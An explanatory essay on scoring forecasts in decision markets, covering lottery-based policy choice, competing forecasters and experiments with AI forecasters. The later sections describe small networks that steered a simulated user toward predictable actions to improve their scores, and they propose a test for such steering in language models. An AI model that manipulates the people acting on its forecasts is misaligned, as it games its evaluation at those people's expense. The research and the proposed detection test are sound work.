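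Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead about a decision's effect, because the decision may reveal something about the world. Suppose the government reinforces a dam only if inspectors find cracks. A cracked dam has a 40% chance of collapse, or 20% after reinforcement, while a sound one has a 5% chance. The correct forecasts are 20% if the government reinforces the dam and 5% if it doesn't, even though reinforcement halves a cracked dam's risk. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight makes this objection to choosing policies by prediction market and argues that promising to follow the market's choice doesn't solve the problem. One commenter replied that the distortion mainly affects options that are unlikely to win, so the market might still pick the best one.

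### Choosing a policy at random

Both problems disappear if the government chooses by lottery. A random choice reveals nothing about hidden cracks, and every conditional forecast has some chance of a score. To stop the forecaster from gaining by influencing the odds, the scorer divides each score by the probability of the policy that was chosen. Suppose the better-looking policy gets a 90% chance and the other 10%. If *A* and *B* are the expected Brier scores for the two forecasts, the expected result is

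0.9 × (*A* ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (*B* ÷ 0.1) = *A* + *B*.

The odds cancel out, so the expected total penalty depends only on accuracy. In the example with chances of 50% and 25%, honest forecasts have an expected total of 0.44. Saying 20% instead of 50% for the first policy raises it to 0.53, so lying no longer improves the forecaster's score.

The drawback is that the government must sometimes follow a policy it believes is worse. With 90–10 odds, its average chance of success falls from 50% to 47.5%. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that the guarantee of honesty requires every option to have some chance of selection. Hudson objects that people can't credibly promise to take a disastrous action, however small the chance. A tiny chance also means a longer wait for evidence. If a government made one such decision a decade and gave an option a 1% chance each time, it would wait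 a thousand years on average to score one forecast about that option.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores forecasts against observable substitutes for the outcomes. This removes the need to make decisions by lottery, but the result then depends on how well the substitutes match the outcomes.

Hudson's alternative is to score two forecasters against each other. Making the outcome more predictable helps both equally, so neither can improve its relative score that way. Suppose one forecaster says 20% for the better policy and the other honestly says 50%. A government that believes the more favourable forecast for each policy still picks the better one, and the dishonest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.34, worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two AI models that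 share a mistaken belief could both be wrong and still tie, and a policy that neither recommends still produces no outcome to check their forecasts against.

### Experiments with AI forecasters

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained in the usual way became very accurate about the action taken, because they steered the simulated user towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for all eight actions together got worse, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. Competing networks kept improving on both measures. The experiment shows that competition can prevent steering, but not how often steering would arise by itself, because Hudson's training method explicitly rewarded networks for their effect on the user's choice.

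Park (2026) tested more current systems in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, telling GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro how market forecasts affect prices and then having them forecast past booms and busts, including the dot-com bubble. The models' forecasts couldn't change past prices, so the test examines whether models understand feedback in markets but can't show whether they would use their own forecasts to move prices.

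No known experiment has shown a language model steering outcomes through its own forecasts. A tester could look for steering by comparing a model's answers when it expects people to act on them with its answers when it expects people to ignore them. A difference alone wouldn't prove steering, because an honest forecaster should also allow for people's reactions. The tester would also need to know how the forecast changes the event, which is possible in a simulated world. For example, if a forecast of *p* gave the event a probability of 0.1 + 0.8*p*, an honest model that knew this rule would say 50%, while one that steered for the best Brier score would say 0% or 100%.
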